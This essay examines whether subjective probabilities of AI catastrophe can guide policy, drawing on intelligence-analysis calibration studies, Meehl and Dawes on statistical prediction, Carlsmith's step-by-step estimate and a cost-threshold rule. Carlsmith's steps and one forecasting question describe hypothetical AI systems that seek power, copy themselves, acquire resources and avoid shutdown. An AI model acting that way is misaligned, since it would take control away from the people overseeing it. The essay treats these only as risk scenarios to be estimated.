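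To correct for underconfidence, the researchers applied the extremizing formula described earlier, with *a* = 2.2, and then moved each result to the nearest value on the analysts' scale. This cut the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from about 13 percentage points to about 5. It also turned every 10% into 0% and every 90% into 100%. That is an improvement on ordinary political questions, at least under the Brier score, but a government that treated a 10% chance of a catastrophe the same way would disregard the warning.

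Studies of US intelligence are smaller and less favorable. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, summarizes two of them. Nicholas Miller found that 199 US judgments about the spread of nuclear weapons were overconfident at first and improved over time. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner found poor calibration in 99 forecasts on various subjects. But the US reports expressed likelihood in words, not numbers, so Stastny and Lehner had readers guess the probabilities the writers meant. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* objects that these guesses closely matched the readers' own opinions, so it is unclear whether the study scored the writers' forecasts or the readers'.

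Friedman's own study is the largest, and its results are much worse. Between 2015 and 2023 he surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. They gave more than 60,000 answers, some about the future but most about current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined. Statements the officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of them would have done better by answering 50% to everything.

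The two studies are compatible because their forecasts were made differently. The officials answered quickly and alone, while the Canadian analysts worked on subjects they knew, chose what to forecast and had managers check the result. Probabilities can be very good when they come from careful, reviewed work, but a senior official's first impression can be worse than no estimate. Estimates of p(doom) come from both kinds of process. XPT participants spent months writing and debating their reasons, but many of the figures that reach the news come from a post or an interview.

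Overconfidence can be at least partly corrected. Friedman randomly chose some officials to read a short explanation of how earlier groups had been overconfident. They spent an average of two minutes on it, and their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others (lower is better).

### How numbers change what officials choose

Some intelligence professionals worry that putting a number on a guess makes it look scientific and will lead officials to act too boldly. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested this with hypothetical decisions about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and aid to local forces fighting an insurgency. They randomly assigned participants to read the probabilities in words or as percentages, converting "likely", for example, to 65%. Participants then rated their support for acting and for waiting for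 more information, each on a seven-point scale.

| Participants | Decisions | Change in support for acting when numbers replaced words |
|---|---|---|
| 1,458 people recruited online | All three | −0.45 |
| 208 national security officials | All three | −0.10 (could easily be chance) |
| 199 officials at a second military college | Hostage rescue only | −0.81 |

Numbers made people clearly more cautious in two of the three groups and did not make them consistently bolder in any group. The second group of officials also became more willing to wait, by almost a full point. The results for the two groups of officials differ less than they appear to in the table, because the second group read only one version of the hostage rescue, in which the chance that the hostages were at the location was given as "likely" or 65%. On that version, the first group's support also fell, by 0.92.

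One possible reason is that "likely" sounds better than 65%. Collins and Mandel found that words carry an implied recommendation, so an official who reads that a rescue is "likely" to find the hostages may take that as some encouragement to go ahead. This may not fully explain the effect, because the online participants' support for the rescue also fell when 50% replaced "even chance".

The experiment is good evidence against the fear that numbers make officials reckless, but it is harder to apply to AI. The main probabilities in the hostage scenario were between 50% and 80%, far above most estimates of extinction risk from AI, and the risky option was clearly to act. In AI policy, some people think the risky action is to build more powerful systems, while others, including Narayanan and Kapoor, think it is to restrict them. Officials who prefer caution would still have to decide which of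 these to oppose.

In a second experiment, participants estimated probabilities themselves for 35 questions about foreign policy. People who answered in percentages were more overconfident than those who chose from seven phrases, especially if they were poor forecasters. The researchers had suspected this might happen because someone who is nearly sure tends to start at 100% and come down only to 95%, while a phrase such as "very likely" also covers lower probabilities. So it may be best to have skilled or trained people produce the numbers and let everyone else read them.

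### What the precedent can support

These cases do answer the broad objection that a probability is unacceptable without a frequency or a model behind it. When the president's advisers estimated how likely it was that bin Laden was living in the suspicious house, they had no set of similar past cases to count and no theory from which to calculate the answer, so a critic who makes this objection would have to reject their estimates too. But the president still had to decide, and it would have been strange to forbid his advisers to say how likely they thought it was.

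But governments also act on bad estimates. The invasion of Iraq rested partly on a confident but mistaken judgment about weapons. Morell later wrote that the analysts' biggest mistake was failing to ask themselves rigorously how confident they were, rather than reaching the wrong conclusion. Officials' use of subjective probabilities shows only that the practice is familiar. Evidence that the probabilities are any good has to come from studies like the Canadian one, and those don't come close to covering rare events decades away.

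The raid's success does not show who was right about the odds. The team leader had put the probability of bin Laden's presence at 95% and the Red Team had put it at 40%, so his presence was 2.4 times as likely under the team leader's estimate. An observer who had trusted both estimates equally before the raid should afterwards have given about 70% of her trust to the team leader's and 30% to the Red Team's. Friedman and Zeckhauser warn against inferring a sound process from a good outcome.

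The raid and a forecast of extinction differ most in their evidence. Bin Laden either lived in the house or did not, and analysts could look for traces of his presence. They could list the main alternatives and ask how well each fitted what they had seen. The counterterrorism officials had recently made similar judgments and found out whether they were correct. Extinction from AI depends on systems that nobody has built and choices that people have not yet made. Questions about the present can still be hard, since Friedman's officials were similarly overconfident about current facts and about the future. But analysts can investigate such questions and get answers soon enough to learn from them.

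This difference also affects how a government can use conflicting estimates. The highest estimate Obama received was about three times the lowest, and any reasonable way of weighting his advisers gave a figure well above 50%. Among the XPT's AI experts, the middle half of estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%, a 48-fold range. A policymaker who gives those two figures equal weight gets about 6%. If she gives the higher one only a tenth of the weight, she gets 1.4%. Friedman and Zeckhauser's method still produces a single number, but that number depends mostly on whom she decides to believe, and she has no recent successes like those of the counterterrorism officials to guide that decision.

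## What clinical versus statistical prediction shows about judgment

Obama's advisers had all seen the same intelligence about the house in Abbottabad, but they weighed it in their heads and came to very different answers. Psychologists have spent decades testing whether experts should weigh evidence this way. In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl compared predictions that clinicians made by studying information about a person with predictions made by putting the same information into a fixed formula. The formula usually did at least as well.

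### Meehl's comparison

Recht (2025) explains in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* that Meehl kept the question narrow. The question has only a few possible outcomes, as when predicting whether a prisoner will commit another crime if released. The clinician and the formula use the same data, which can include a clinician's own observations of a patient. Researchers compare the average accuracy of the two over many cases.

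One of the earliest formulas came from the sociologist Ernest Burgess, who worked with the Illinois parole board in the 1920s. He chose 21 factors, such as a man's age, his offense and whether he had ever held a job, and gave each man one point for every favorable factor. Only one of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Burgess also used the records of 1,000 men to compare his method with the judgments of two prison psychiatrists.

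| | Correct when predicting success on parole | Correct when predicting a violation |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's points | 86% | 51% |

Burgess's point method did about as well as the better psychiatrist on each kind of prediction. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", while Burgess's method gave a prediction for every man.

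*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), by Grove, Zald and colleagues, combined the results of 136 studies of health and behavior. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average, and substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. In one breakdown, given by Recht, the formula won clearly in 46% of the comparisons, the two roughly tied in 48%, and the clinician won clearly in less than 6%. Recht reports a similar pattern in Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues' 2006 meta-analysis of 48 predictions, although clinicians won 10% of the time there. So the formula's usual advantage is modest, but clinicians rarely beat it by much.

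Meehl knew that a clinician may notice something a statistical formula leaves out. In his example, a table shows that a Professor Glotz goes to the movies on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the table. Meehl proposed counting how often clinicians are right when they call a case special. People who think AI is unlike every earlier technology are also calling a case special, but nobody has counted how often such claims about new technologies turn out to be right.

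### Equal weights

Statisticians normally choose a formula's weights by finding which ones would have worked best on past cases. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, showed that much cruder weights often work well too. He studied admissions to the psychology program at the University of Oregon, where the faculty later rated the students. An equal-weight rule added up each applicant's test score, undergraduate grades and college selectivity.

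The three measures use different units, so each must first be standardized by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how far applicants typically are from the average. Suppose the committee is choosing between Clara and Dan. Their test scores and grades come from an example of Dawes's, and the other figures are invented.

| Measure | Average | Standard deviation | Clara | Clara, standardized | Dan | Dan, standardized |
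|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test score | 650 | 100 | 750 | +1.0 | 680 | +0.3 |
| Grades | 3.5 | 0.2 | 3.3 | −1.0 | 3.7 | +1.0 |
| College selectivity | 3 | 1 | 4 | +1.0 | 3 | 0.0 |
| **Total** | | | | **+1.0** | | **+1.3** |

Dan has the higher total, so the committee should prefer him.

At Oregon, totals like these had a correlation of 0.48 with the later faculty ratings. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.) The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of only 0.19. However, Dawes could use just 23 of the 111 students for that figure, because the committee had kept changing its rating scale. He found the same pattern in four other comparisons.

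| What the judges predicted | Average judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether patients were neurotic or psychotic | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades (judges from Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Illinois students' grades (judges from Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
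| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | Not reported |

Equal weights predicted better than the average judge every time. Even random weights did at least as well as the judges, provided each weight had the right sign, so that better grades, for example, raised a student's total. Fitted weights clearly beat equal weights only for the psychiatric patients, where the researchers had 861 cases and 11 predictors. According to Dawes, fitted weights may need 15 or 20 cases per predictor before they do better than equal ones.

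He also had a rule for marriages, which was to subtract how often a couple argues from how often they have sex (Harford, 2026, *The surprising power of simple predictions*). In one set of data, all 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they had sex, and 28 of the 30 happy couples had sex more often than they argued.

Dawes concluded that experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features of each and then rated how severe the disease was overall. The overall ratings were almost unrelated to how long the patients lived, but the features the doctors had recorded did predict survival when a statistician combined them in a formula.

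### Applying the result to AI risk

Defenders of numerical estimates can infer that explicit, structured judgment is better than an unaided impression, even when the structure is rough. A forecaster who lists what an AI catastrophe would require, puts a number on each part and combines the numbers by a fixed rule would then deserve more trust than one who gives only a total.

Dawes thought weighting predictors equally could help even where nobody can measure the outcome yet. He wanted admissions committees to predict "professional self-actualization", which he could not define precisely and nobody could assess until at least 20 years after a student's doctorate. But he was fairly sure that it depended on intelligence and past accomplishments, and he saw no reason to fall back on intuition just because the data were missing. A defender of numerical AI risk estimates could make the same argument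 about AI catastrophe.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because researchers checked the successful rules against many known outcomes. Recht's mathematical argument shows why those outcomes matter. Suppose 100 men have identical answers on all of Burgess's factors, and 30 of them commit another crime. Anyone who knows only those answers has to give all 100 men the same probability, and 30% produces the best average Brier score. The formula therefore wins almost by definition, as long as future prisoners behave like past ones. If they behave completely differently, Recht writes, neither the clinician nor the formula has a good way to predict what they will do. For extinction from AI, there is no group of past cases from which to calculate a rate.

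Equal weights need less data, but someone still has to know whether each predictor raises or lowers the total. If the committee wrongly believed that good grades were a bad sign and subtracted them, Clara would score +3.0 and Dan −0.7. People who study AI disagree about the direction of some important factors. Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions on AI development would probably make extinction more likely, while many supporters of restrictions think the opposite. An equal-weight rule cannot settle this disagreement, because restrictions would raise or lower its risk estimate depending on who chose the sign.

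An equal-weight total is also not a probability. Dan's +1.3 puts him ahead of Clara, but the committee would need to see how earlier students with similar totals turned out to tell whether he has a 40% or a 90% chance of doing well. Dawes defended correlations as a test because most social decisions involve choosing the better option. But a policymaker with a p(doom) has only one future to assess and needs to know how likely the catastrophe is, so a good ranking would not be enough.

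The evidence is more useful against some of the published estimates. A gut-feeling p(doom), such as the kind Hinton called "a wild guess", is like the clinicians' judgments in Meehl's comparison. The clinicians were experts with real cases in front of them, and they often knew how similar cases had ended, yet they tended to do no better than simple arithmetic. This does not make AI researchers' impressions worthless, since most of the judges in Dawes's table had some skill and there is no tested formula for AI catastrophe to use instead. But it is a good reason to ask researchers for the separate parts of their estimates.

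### Carlsmith's six steps

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), a report written at the grantmaking organization Open Philanthropy, gives such an estimate. Carlsmith considered one kind of disaster by 2070, in which people lose control of AI systems that seek power. Each probability below assumes that all the earlier steps have happened.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
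|---|---|---|
| 1. People can affordably build AI systems that make plans, understand the value of power and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring it | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 13.5% |
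| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith loosely defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. Such an event need not kill everyone, so his 5% estimate is not directly comparable with the XPT's estimates of extinction.

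The product is very sensitive to the probability given to each step. If Carlsmith had made each of the first five probabilities 10 percentage points higher, the result would have been 12.0%, compared with 1.8% if he had made them 10 points lower. Few people could say with confidence whether the third probability should be 30%, 40% or 50%. When Carlsmith tried his own low and high values, he got results from about 1% to about 40%, and he admitted that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he raised that estimate to more than 10%.

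Carlsmith's calculation is less robust than Dawes's equal weights. If two predictors are unrelated, the totals from doubling the weight of the first correlate at 0.80 with the totals from doubling the weight of the second, so the two rules rank people similarly. Carlsmith's errors matter more because he needs the level of the product to be right, and a forecaster who estimates too high or too low tends to do so at every step. His inputs are also judgments about the future, whereas the doctors in the Hodgkin's study could see the features they recorded.

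The steps do help people find out where they disagree. Carlsmith also wrote a version with only three steps. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI, gave his own numbers for that version in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build the systems | 65% | 85% |
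| Safe versions are much harder to build than attractive but dangerous ones | 35% | 95% |
| The dangerous ones disempower humanity, with catastrophic results | 20% | 95% |
| **Product** | **about 5%** | **77%** |

Carlsmith's total would rise only to 6% if he accepted Soares's figure for the first step, but to about 22% if he accepted Soares's figure for the third step instead. They could therefore spend years arguing about the first step, when powerful AI will arrive, without getting much closer to agreement. They could not have learned this from their totals alone (5% and 77%).

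Other researchers can also investigate the steps one at a time. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) examines the evidence for claims that closely follow Carlsmith's. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* raises five challenges to mathematical results that people use to argue that AI systems with many different goals would seek power. Someone who finds his criticisms convincing can lower the probabilities of the steps that depend on this idea and recalculate the overall estimate. It is much harder to know how much to adjust an overall impression of the risk in response to the same criticisms.

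### Does multiplying steps make the risk look too small?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls a common misuse of this method the "multiple stage fallacy". Max Harms, who also works there, explains it in a reply to the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who had multiplied five steps to get a 2.6% chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI (90% × 30% × 30% × 40% × 80%). Yudkowsky describes three mistakes:

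- People do not change their minds enough when they imagine that the earlier steps have happened. Nate Silver's 2% for Trump's nomination had this problem, and an estimate of AI risk could have it too if several steps depend on AI being hard to control.
- They forget that a catastrophe could happen by a route that skips some of the steps.
- They prefer middling probabilities, so adding more steps can make almost anything look unlikely.

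Carlsmith anticipated all three problems. He tries to avoid the first problem when he explains the fourth step, saying that accepting the second and third steps makes the fourth much more likely. He agrees that his 5% leaves out some routes, and would add perhaps one or two percentage points for them. He wrote the three-step version to reduce the effect of having many steps, and it also came to about 5%. But he chose its numbers to be consistent with the original ones, so the similar result is weak evidence that the number of steps made no difference.

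He also has a good reply to people who would rather estimate the total directly, which is that some events really do require many conditions, and a short argument can hide them. Bentham's Bulldog similarly points out that people often make the opposite mistake, the conjunction fallacy, and fail to notice how improbable a long series of conditions is. Multiplication can mislead, but that does not show that an overall impression would mislead less.

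Multiplying probabilities can also make the risk look large. Harms imagines someone who divides survival into steps by estimating, for each of the next hundred years, the chance that humanity avoids being killed by a superintelligent AI. A 99% chance for each year sounds cautious and reasonable, but it implies only a 37% chance of surviving all hundred years and a 63% chance of extinction. Dividing an outcome into steps biases the estimate against that outcome. Researchers could measure the size of this bias by randomly asking some people for the steps to catastrophe, some for the steps to survival and some for a single overall probability. If the three groups gave very different answers, at least two of the methods would be misleading, though the experiment could not show which answer was closest to the truth.

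Leaving out other routes to catastrophe is easier to correct, because a forecaster can estimate them separately and add them, allowing for any overlap. Bentham's Bulldog put the chance of a catastrophe from people misusing a superintelligent AI at 8%, about three times his 2.6% for misaligned AI. Quoting the 2.6% as his p(doom) would therefore omit most of the risk he estimated.

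## How a rough estimate can inform a decision

Carlsmith's central estimate of AI risk moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. Some decisions would be the same anywhere in that range, though an insurer could not use such a rough figure to set a premium. A reader commenting on Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* thinks policy should be very similar whether the chance of human extinction is 2% or 17%, since either way people should try to lower it by a few orders of magnitude. The argument in *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* needs only a lower limit on the probability. If there is even a 1% chance that within a decade people will develop technology that humanity might not survive, the danger deserves urgent research and some spending on precautions.

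To decide how much to spend, a government needs to know how likely a catastrophe must be before a particular measure is worth its cost, and neither argument establishes that.

### The threshold rule

Suppose a catastrophe has probability *p* and would cause a loss *L*. A government can pay *C* for a measure that removes a fraction *r* of the risk. If it does nothing, its expected loss is *pL*. If it adopts the measure, it pays *C* and still faces an expected loss of (1 − *r*)*pL*. The measure is worthwhile if *C* + (1 − *r*)*pL* is less than *pL*, which simplifies to:

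*p* > *C* / (*rL*)

In an invented example, the measure costs $10 billion and removes 1% of the risk of a catastrophe that would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of world output. The threshold for acting is then a 1% probability of catastrophe. At the XPT superforecasters' median of 0.38% for extinction, the measure prevents an expected loss of $3.8 billion, which is less than it costs. At the AI experts' median of 3%, it prevents an expected loss of $30 billion. If the measure cost only $1 billion, the threshold would fall to 0.1%, and the measure would be worth its cost at both medians.

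| Cost | Share of the risk removed | Threshold | Worthwhile at 0.38%? | Worthwhile at 3%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 1% | 1% | No | Yes |
| $1 billion | 1% | 0.1% | Yes | Yes |
| $10 billion | 0.1% | 10% | No | No |
| $10 billion | 10% | 0.1% | Yes | Yes |
| $5 trillion | 50% | 10% | No | No |

So an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of ten is good enough when the threshold is more than ten times higher or lower. The $1 billion measure in the second row is still worth buying if the experts' 3% is ten times too high, but not if the superforecasters' 0.38% is ten times too high.

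A policymaker who is unsure about *p* can use a weighted average, as Obama could have done with his advisers' estimates. If she gives equal weight to 0.1%, 1% and 10%, the average is 3.7%, and she should buy the $10 billion measure. A commenter on *Dissolving AI Risk* shows why it is a mistake to use the geometric average instead, as some people prefer. The geometric average of her three values is the cube root of their product, or 1%. But if there is a 99% chance that the catastrophe is certain and a 1% chance that it is impossible, the geometric average is zero, although the catastrophe is almost certain. The ordinary average has a drawback too. The 10% accounts for nine-tenths of her 3.7%, so her decision depends mostly on how high she thinks the risk could plausibly be, which is the hardest thing to know.

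Hickman, who then worked at Metaculus, defends rough estimates in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. She argues that a solid case for a very unlikely event, such as extinction from an asteroid, is less useful for a decision than many speculative cases for a larger risk. The threshold rule supports her unless the AI estimate is far too high. If an asteroid were known to have a one-in-a-million chance of causing the same $100 trillion loss, even a perfect defense against it would be worth only $100 million. Removing 1% of the AI risk would be worth $3.8 billion at the superforecasters' estimate, and still $380 million if that estimate were ten times too high. If it were a hundred times too high, the asteroid defense would be worth more.

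### What the measure would achieve

The result depends on *r* as much as on *p*, and *r* is no easier to estimate. If the $10 billion measure removes only 0.1% of the risk, even the experts' 3% is too low to justify it. If *p* and *r* could each be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, the expected loss the measure prevents might be anywhere from $100 million to $1 trillion.

Even a perfect estimate of *p* would not show a government which measures work. Harford recalls a mainframe maker whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power but had not thought seriously about whether people would get it from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles. The company could have been right about total demand and still made the wrong products.

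It is also unclear what someone estimating *p* should assume about other people's precautions. A reader commenting on *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* draws a comparison with asteroids. If everyone were certain that humanity would deflect a dangerous asteroid, the chance of extinction would be close to zero, but it would be absurd to conclude that nobody needs to act. Scientists avoid this problem by estimating the risk without any human response. That is impossible for AI, which exists only because people build it. Companies also make their systems more controllable as part of ordinary product development, so there is no clear case without precautions to start from. The reader concludes that probabilities of AI extinction are useless for policy.

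Another of Hanania's readers similarly argues that some forecasts may be low because the forecasters expect governments to regulate AI. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is 3% without regulation and 0.5% with it, and that regulation is 90% likely. Her overall estimate is 0.75%. If a government decided not to regulate because that estimate was low, the risk would be 3% by her own reckoning.

These objections are good reasons to ask for two forecasts, one with a given measure and one without it. But the difference between them may be too small to judge. A measure that costs $10 billion pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a $100 trillion loss by 0.01 percentage points. Nobody can tell by introspection whether a measure would reduce the risk from 3% to 2.99%, so someone would have to work out *r* by studying how the measure would prevent harm.

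Larger effects are easier to ask about. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI systems reached certain benchmarks, such as matching expert teams at solving laboratory problems in virology. Participants were also asked how well safeguards would work. The answers are still judgments, but they cover both quantities that a government needs.

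The size of the loss can matter even more. Some people put the loss from extinction at far more than $100 trillion because it would also prevent future generations from being born. As *L* grows, the threshold approaches zero, and almost any probability justifies almost any measure. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God, however unlikely he is to exist, because the loss from being wrong is infinite. They worry that even a 1% risk to billions of lives would seem to justify drastic steps such as stopping AI development.

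The last row of the table could represent such a step, with a cost of $5 trillion and half of the risk removed. Neither XPT median justifies it if the loss is $100 trillion, but both do if the loss is 100 times as large. The critics are right to distrust calculations in which one debatable value decides the result, but here that value is *L*, and the problem would remain even if everyone agreed on *p*.

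### Lightly held probabilities and total ignorance

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander accepts that people hold probabilities about AI less firmly than probabilities about impeachment, and hold those less firmly than a forecast of tomorrow's rain. But he says that someone who gives a number is only reporting the estimate she reached after weighing the arguments, not claiming to be an expert.

Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that when the head of alignment science at Anthropic says "10%", most journalists and other nontechnical people assume they are hearing an expert estimate. A policymaker with a staff can ask how much evidence supports the number, as Alexander suggests, but someone who reads it in a headline usually can't.

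How lightly someone holds a probability also affects what she should do next. Alexander's fair coin and his coin with an unknown bias both have a 50% chance of landing heads, so she should bet the same way on a single toss of either. But suppose each lands heads ten times in a row. The chance of another head is still 50% for the fair coin, but about 92% for the other if every degree of bias was equally likely at the start. Someone betting on the coin with the unknown bias should therefore watch a few tosses first if she can. A government with a lightly held estimate of AI risk likewise has more reason to pay for research and to choose measures it can reverse, provided that it expects to learn something in time.

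Alexander's claim that total ignorance means 50% is harder to defend, because the figure depends on how many outcomes someone lists. If she lists the three outcomes considered earlier and treats them as equally likely, the probability of extinction becomes one third, although she knows no more about AI than before.

Dates cause a similar problem. Suppose she knows nothing about when extinction might happen, and gives a 50% chance of extinction by 2050 and the same chance by 2100. She has then implied that there is no chance of extinction between 2050 and 2100, which is a specific belief she has no basis for.

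A government could not use the 50% rule to set policy. In the earlier example, a 50% risk would make it worth paying up to $500 billion for a measure that removes 1% of that risk. The government would have to pay this for every new technology it knew nothing about. Alexander himself would start from a low number and then raise it, because AI is more likely to destroy the world than a new way of cracking walnuts is. This is sensible, but the forecaster still has to decide how much more dangerous AI is, and that judgment determines nearly all of the estimate.

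### A starting point for disagreement

An estimate may still improve a debate even if nobody trusts it enough to put it into the threshold rule. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that people in policy debates on AI tend to assume the risk is large enough to matter without saying how large they think it is. He wanted the XPT to provide reference figures. The experts and superforecasters might both be wrong, but a legislator could say that she was much more worried than either group and explain what they had missed.

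Karger compares this with surveys of economic forecasters, who have regularly predicted US inflation, growth and unemployment since the 1960s. The comparison is fair for tracking opinions over time, and the Forecasting Research Institute now repeats its surveys through LEAP. But economists learn the actual inflation rate soon afterwards and can correct for a group that keeps guessing too high. Repeated surveys about extinction will only show how opinions have changed.

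Rough estimates can reveal unexpected agreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 people, some very worried about AI and others skeptical. The worried group gave an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 a 20% chance, and the skeptics gave it 0.12%. But for a broader set of terrible outcomes over the next 1,000 years, Karger says, the worried group answered 40% and the skeptics 30%. If both groups had said only whether AI was dangerous, their answers would not have shown how much they disagreed about timing. A policymaker could reasonably conclude that both sides support slow, long-term work on safety but not emergency measures.

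Karger is cautious about how much policymakers should rely on such forecasts. Governments already use forecasts from models they can inspect. He sees less evidence that numbers from a crowd of online forecasters are useful to governments, because officials find it hard to act on an unexplained figure.

Hickman thinks policymakers benefit most from finding the precursors of a catastrophe, and that the exact spread of people's p(doom)s matters less. Narayanan and Kapoor count it against the XPT that a repeat might produce different numbers, but Hickman says forecasts should change as evidence arrives, as Metaculus's did before the invasion of Ukraine. Both can be right, since the numbers could differ because the world has changed or because the organizers chose different people and worded the questions differently. To tell these apart, researchers would have to keep the question and the panel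 the same.

To find precursors systematically, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters for *Conditional Trees* and came up with 75 questions whose answers would significantly change the participants' views of AI risk. The researchers rated each question by its "value of information", which depends on how much an answer would change someone's view and how likely that person thinks the answer is.

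One question in the project with 22 people was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The skeptics said such a finding would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. But they saw only about a 1% chance of it by 2030, so they expected to learn very little from watching for it.

The results for short-term precursors were disappointing overall. Karger put the initial gap between the groups at about 25 percentage points, and the best short-term question would be expected to close only about one point of it. A precursor can still be useful as an alarm. A government could decide today how to respond if an evaluator reported such a system, without waiting for the two groups to agree on *p*.

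### Checking that the numbers fit together

The inconsistent forecasts about a cyberattack that shuts down the power grid, described earlier, come from Hickman's essay. Since today's probability must be the average of the possible later ones, an event with probability *q* can raise a probability of *p* to at most *p*/*q*. Hickman's imagined skeptic puts extinction at one in a million and the attack at 1%, so the attack can raise the probability of extinction to at most one in ten thousand, and only if extinction is impossible without the attack. Hickman has the skeptic go to one in a thousand, ten times that limit.

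Hickman's footnote to the example cites the Forecasting Research Institute's report on the 22-person project but contains no calculation that would explain the figures. She calls the change "a 10x update", but it is a thousandfold increase. A tenfold increase, to one in 100,000, would have been consistent, so she may have miscounted the zeros. The second person in her example passes the check. This person starts at 10%, gives the attack an 80% chance and would move to 10.2% if it happened, which implies a fall to 9.2% if it didn't. The skeptics in the real project also pass, because someone at 0.1% could rise to as much as 10% after an event with a 1% chance.

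Carlsmith's general version of the rule is that nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their probability for something will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold. People who put the risk from AI at 1% should therefore be at least 90% sure that their estimate will never reach 10%. He asks people who dismiss the risk whether they are really that confident.

The slip shows that readers can check numbers, but also that people can easily invent them. Hickman is an accomplished forecaster, and her figures look reasonable until someone multiplies them. They were only an illustration, but people produce real estimates in much the same way. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%*, a blogger describes giving probabilities to 11 claims and calculating a risk of about 37.5%. The blogger thought this was far too high, adjusted it for various biases and arrived at 3.38%. A year later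 the estimate was 17.42%. The blogger had reasons for each step, and a fivefold rise does not break Carlsmith's rule if the rise seemed unlikely beforehand. But the blogger's sense of what the answer should be helped determine the 3.38% figure, and giving it to two decimal places hides this.

Nuclear regulators had similar doubts when they began to calculate the risk of severe accidents. According to *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, an adviser on the first large US study asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Critics attacked the report when it appeared in 1975, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission partly rejected its findings four years later. The study was still useful because its assumptions were explicit and reviewers could challenge them one at a time. But reactor engineers could count how often pumps and valves failed, while someone who challenges one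 of the blogger's 11 probabilities can usually offer only another opinion.

### Policies that hold up across all estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor would avoid the problem by choosing policies that are compatible with a range of estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk of extinction is negligible. One reader replied that the policies should also help if the risk is high.

The threshold rule shows when this works. Suppose a measure also has ordinary benefits *B*, such as fewer deaths from natural epidemics or less damage from cybercrime. It is worthwhile if *B* + *rpL* is greater than *C*. If *B* alone exceeds *C*, and the measure does not increase the risk of extinction, it is worthwhile for every value of *p*. An advantage of the critics' approach is that a government can adopt such a measure without any view on p(doom), and people who disagree about AI can support it together.

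The government would still need other probabilities, because most of the ordinary benefits come from preventing events that may not happen. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for pandemics. In *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, they also complain that hardly anyone in cybersecurity models catastrophic risks. They point out that Lloyd's, the insurance market, does not cover severe state-backed cyberattacks, because the losses could greatly exceed what insurers can absorb. Lloyd's could decide this from the size of the possible loss without settling on a probability, but a government deciding how much to spend on protecting hospitals and power stations can't decline the risk.

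A government also cannot afford every policy that passes. Suppose it has $10 billion and must choose between two measures that each cost that much. One improves pandemic preparation and the other protects computer networks. All the figures are invented, and the loss from extinction is again $100 trillion.

| Measure | Ordinary benefits minus cost | Share of AI extinction risk removed | Total net benefit at 0.38% | Total net benefit at 3% |
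|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic preparation | $5 billion | 0.1% | $5.4 billion | $8 billion |
| Network protection | $1 billion | 1% | $4.8 billion | $31 billion |

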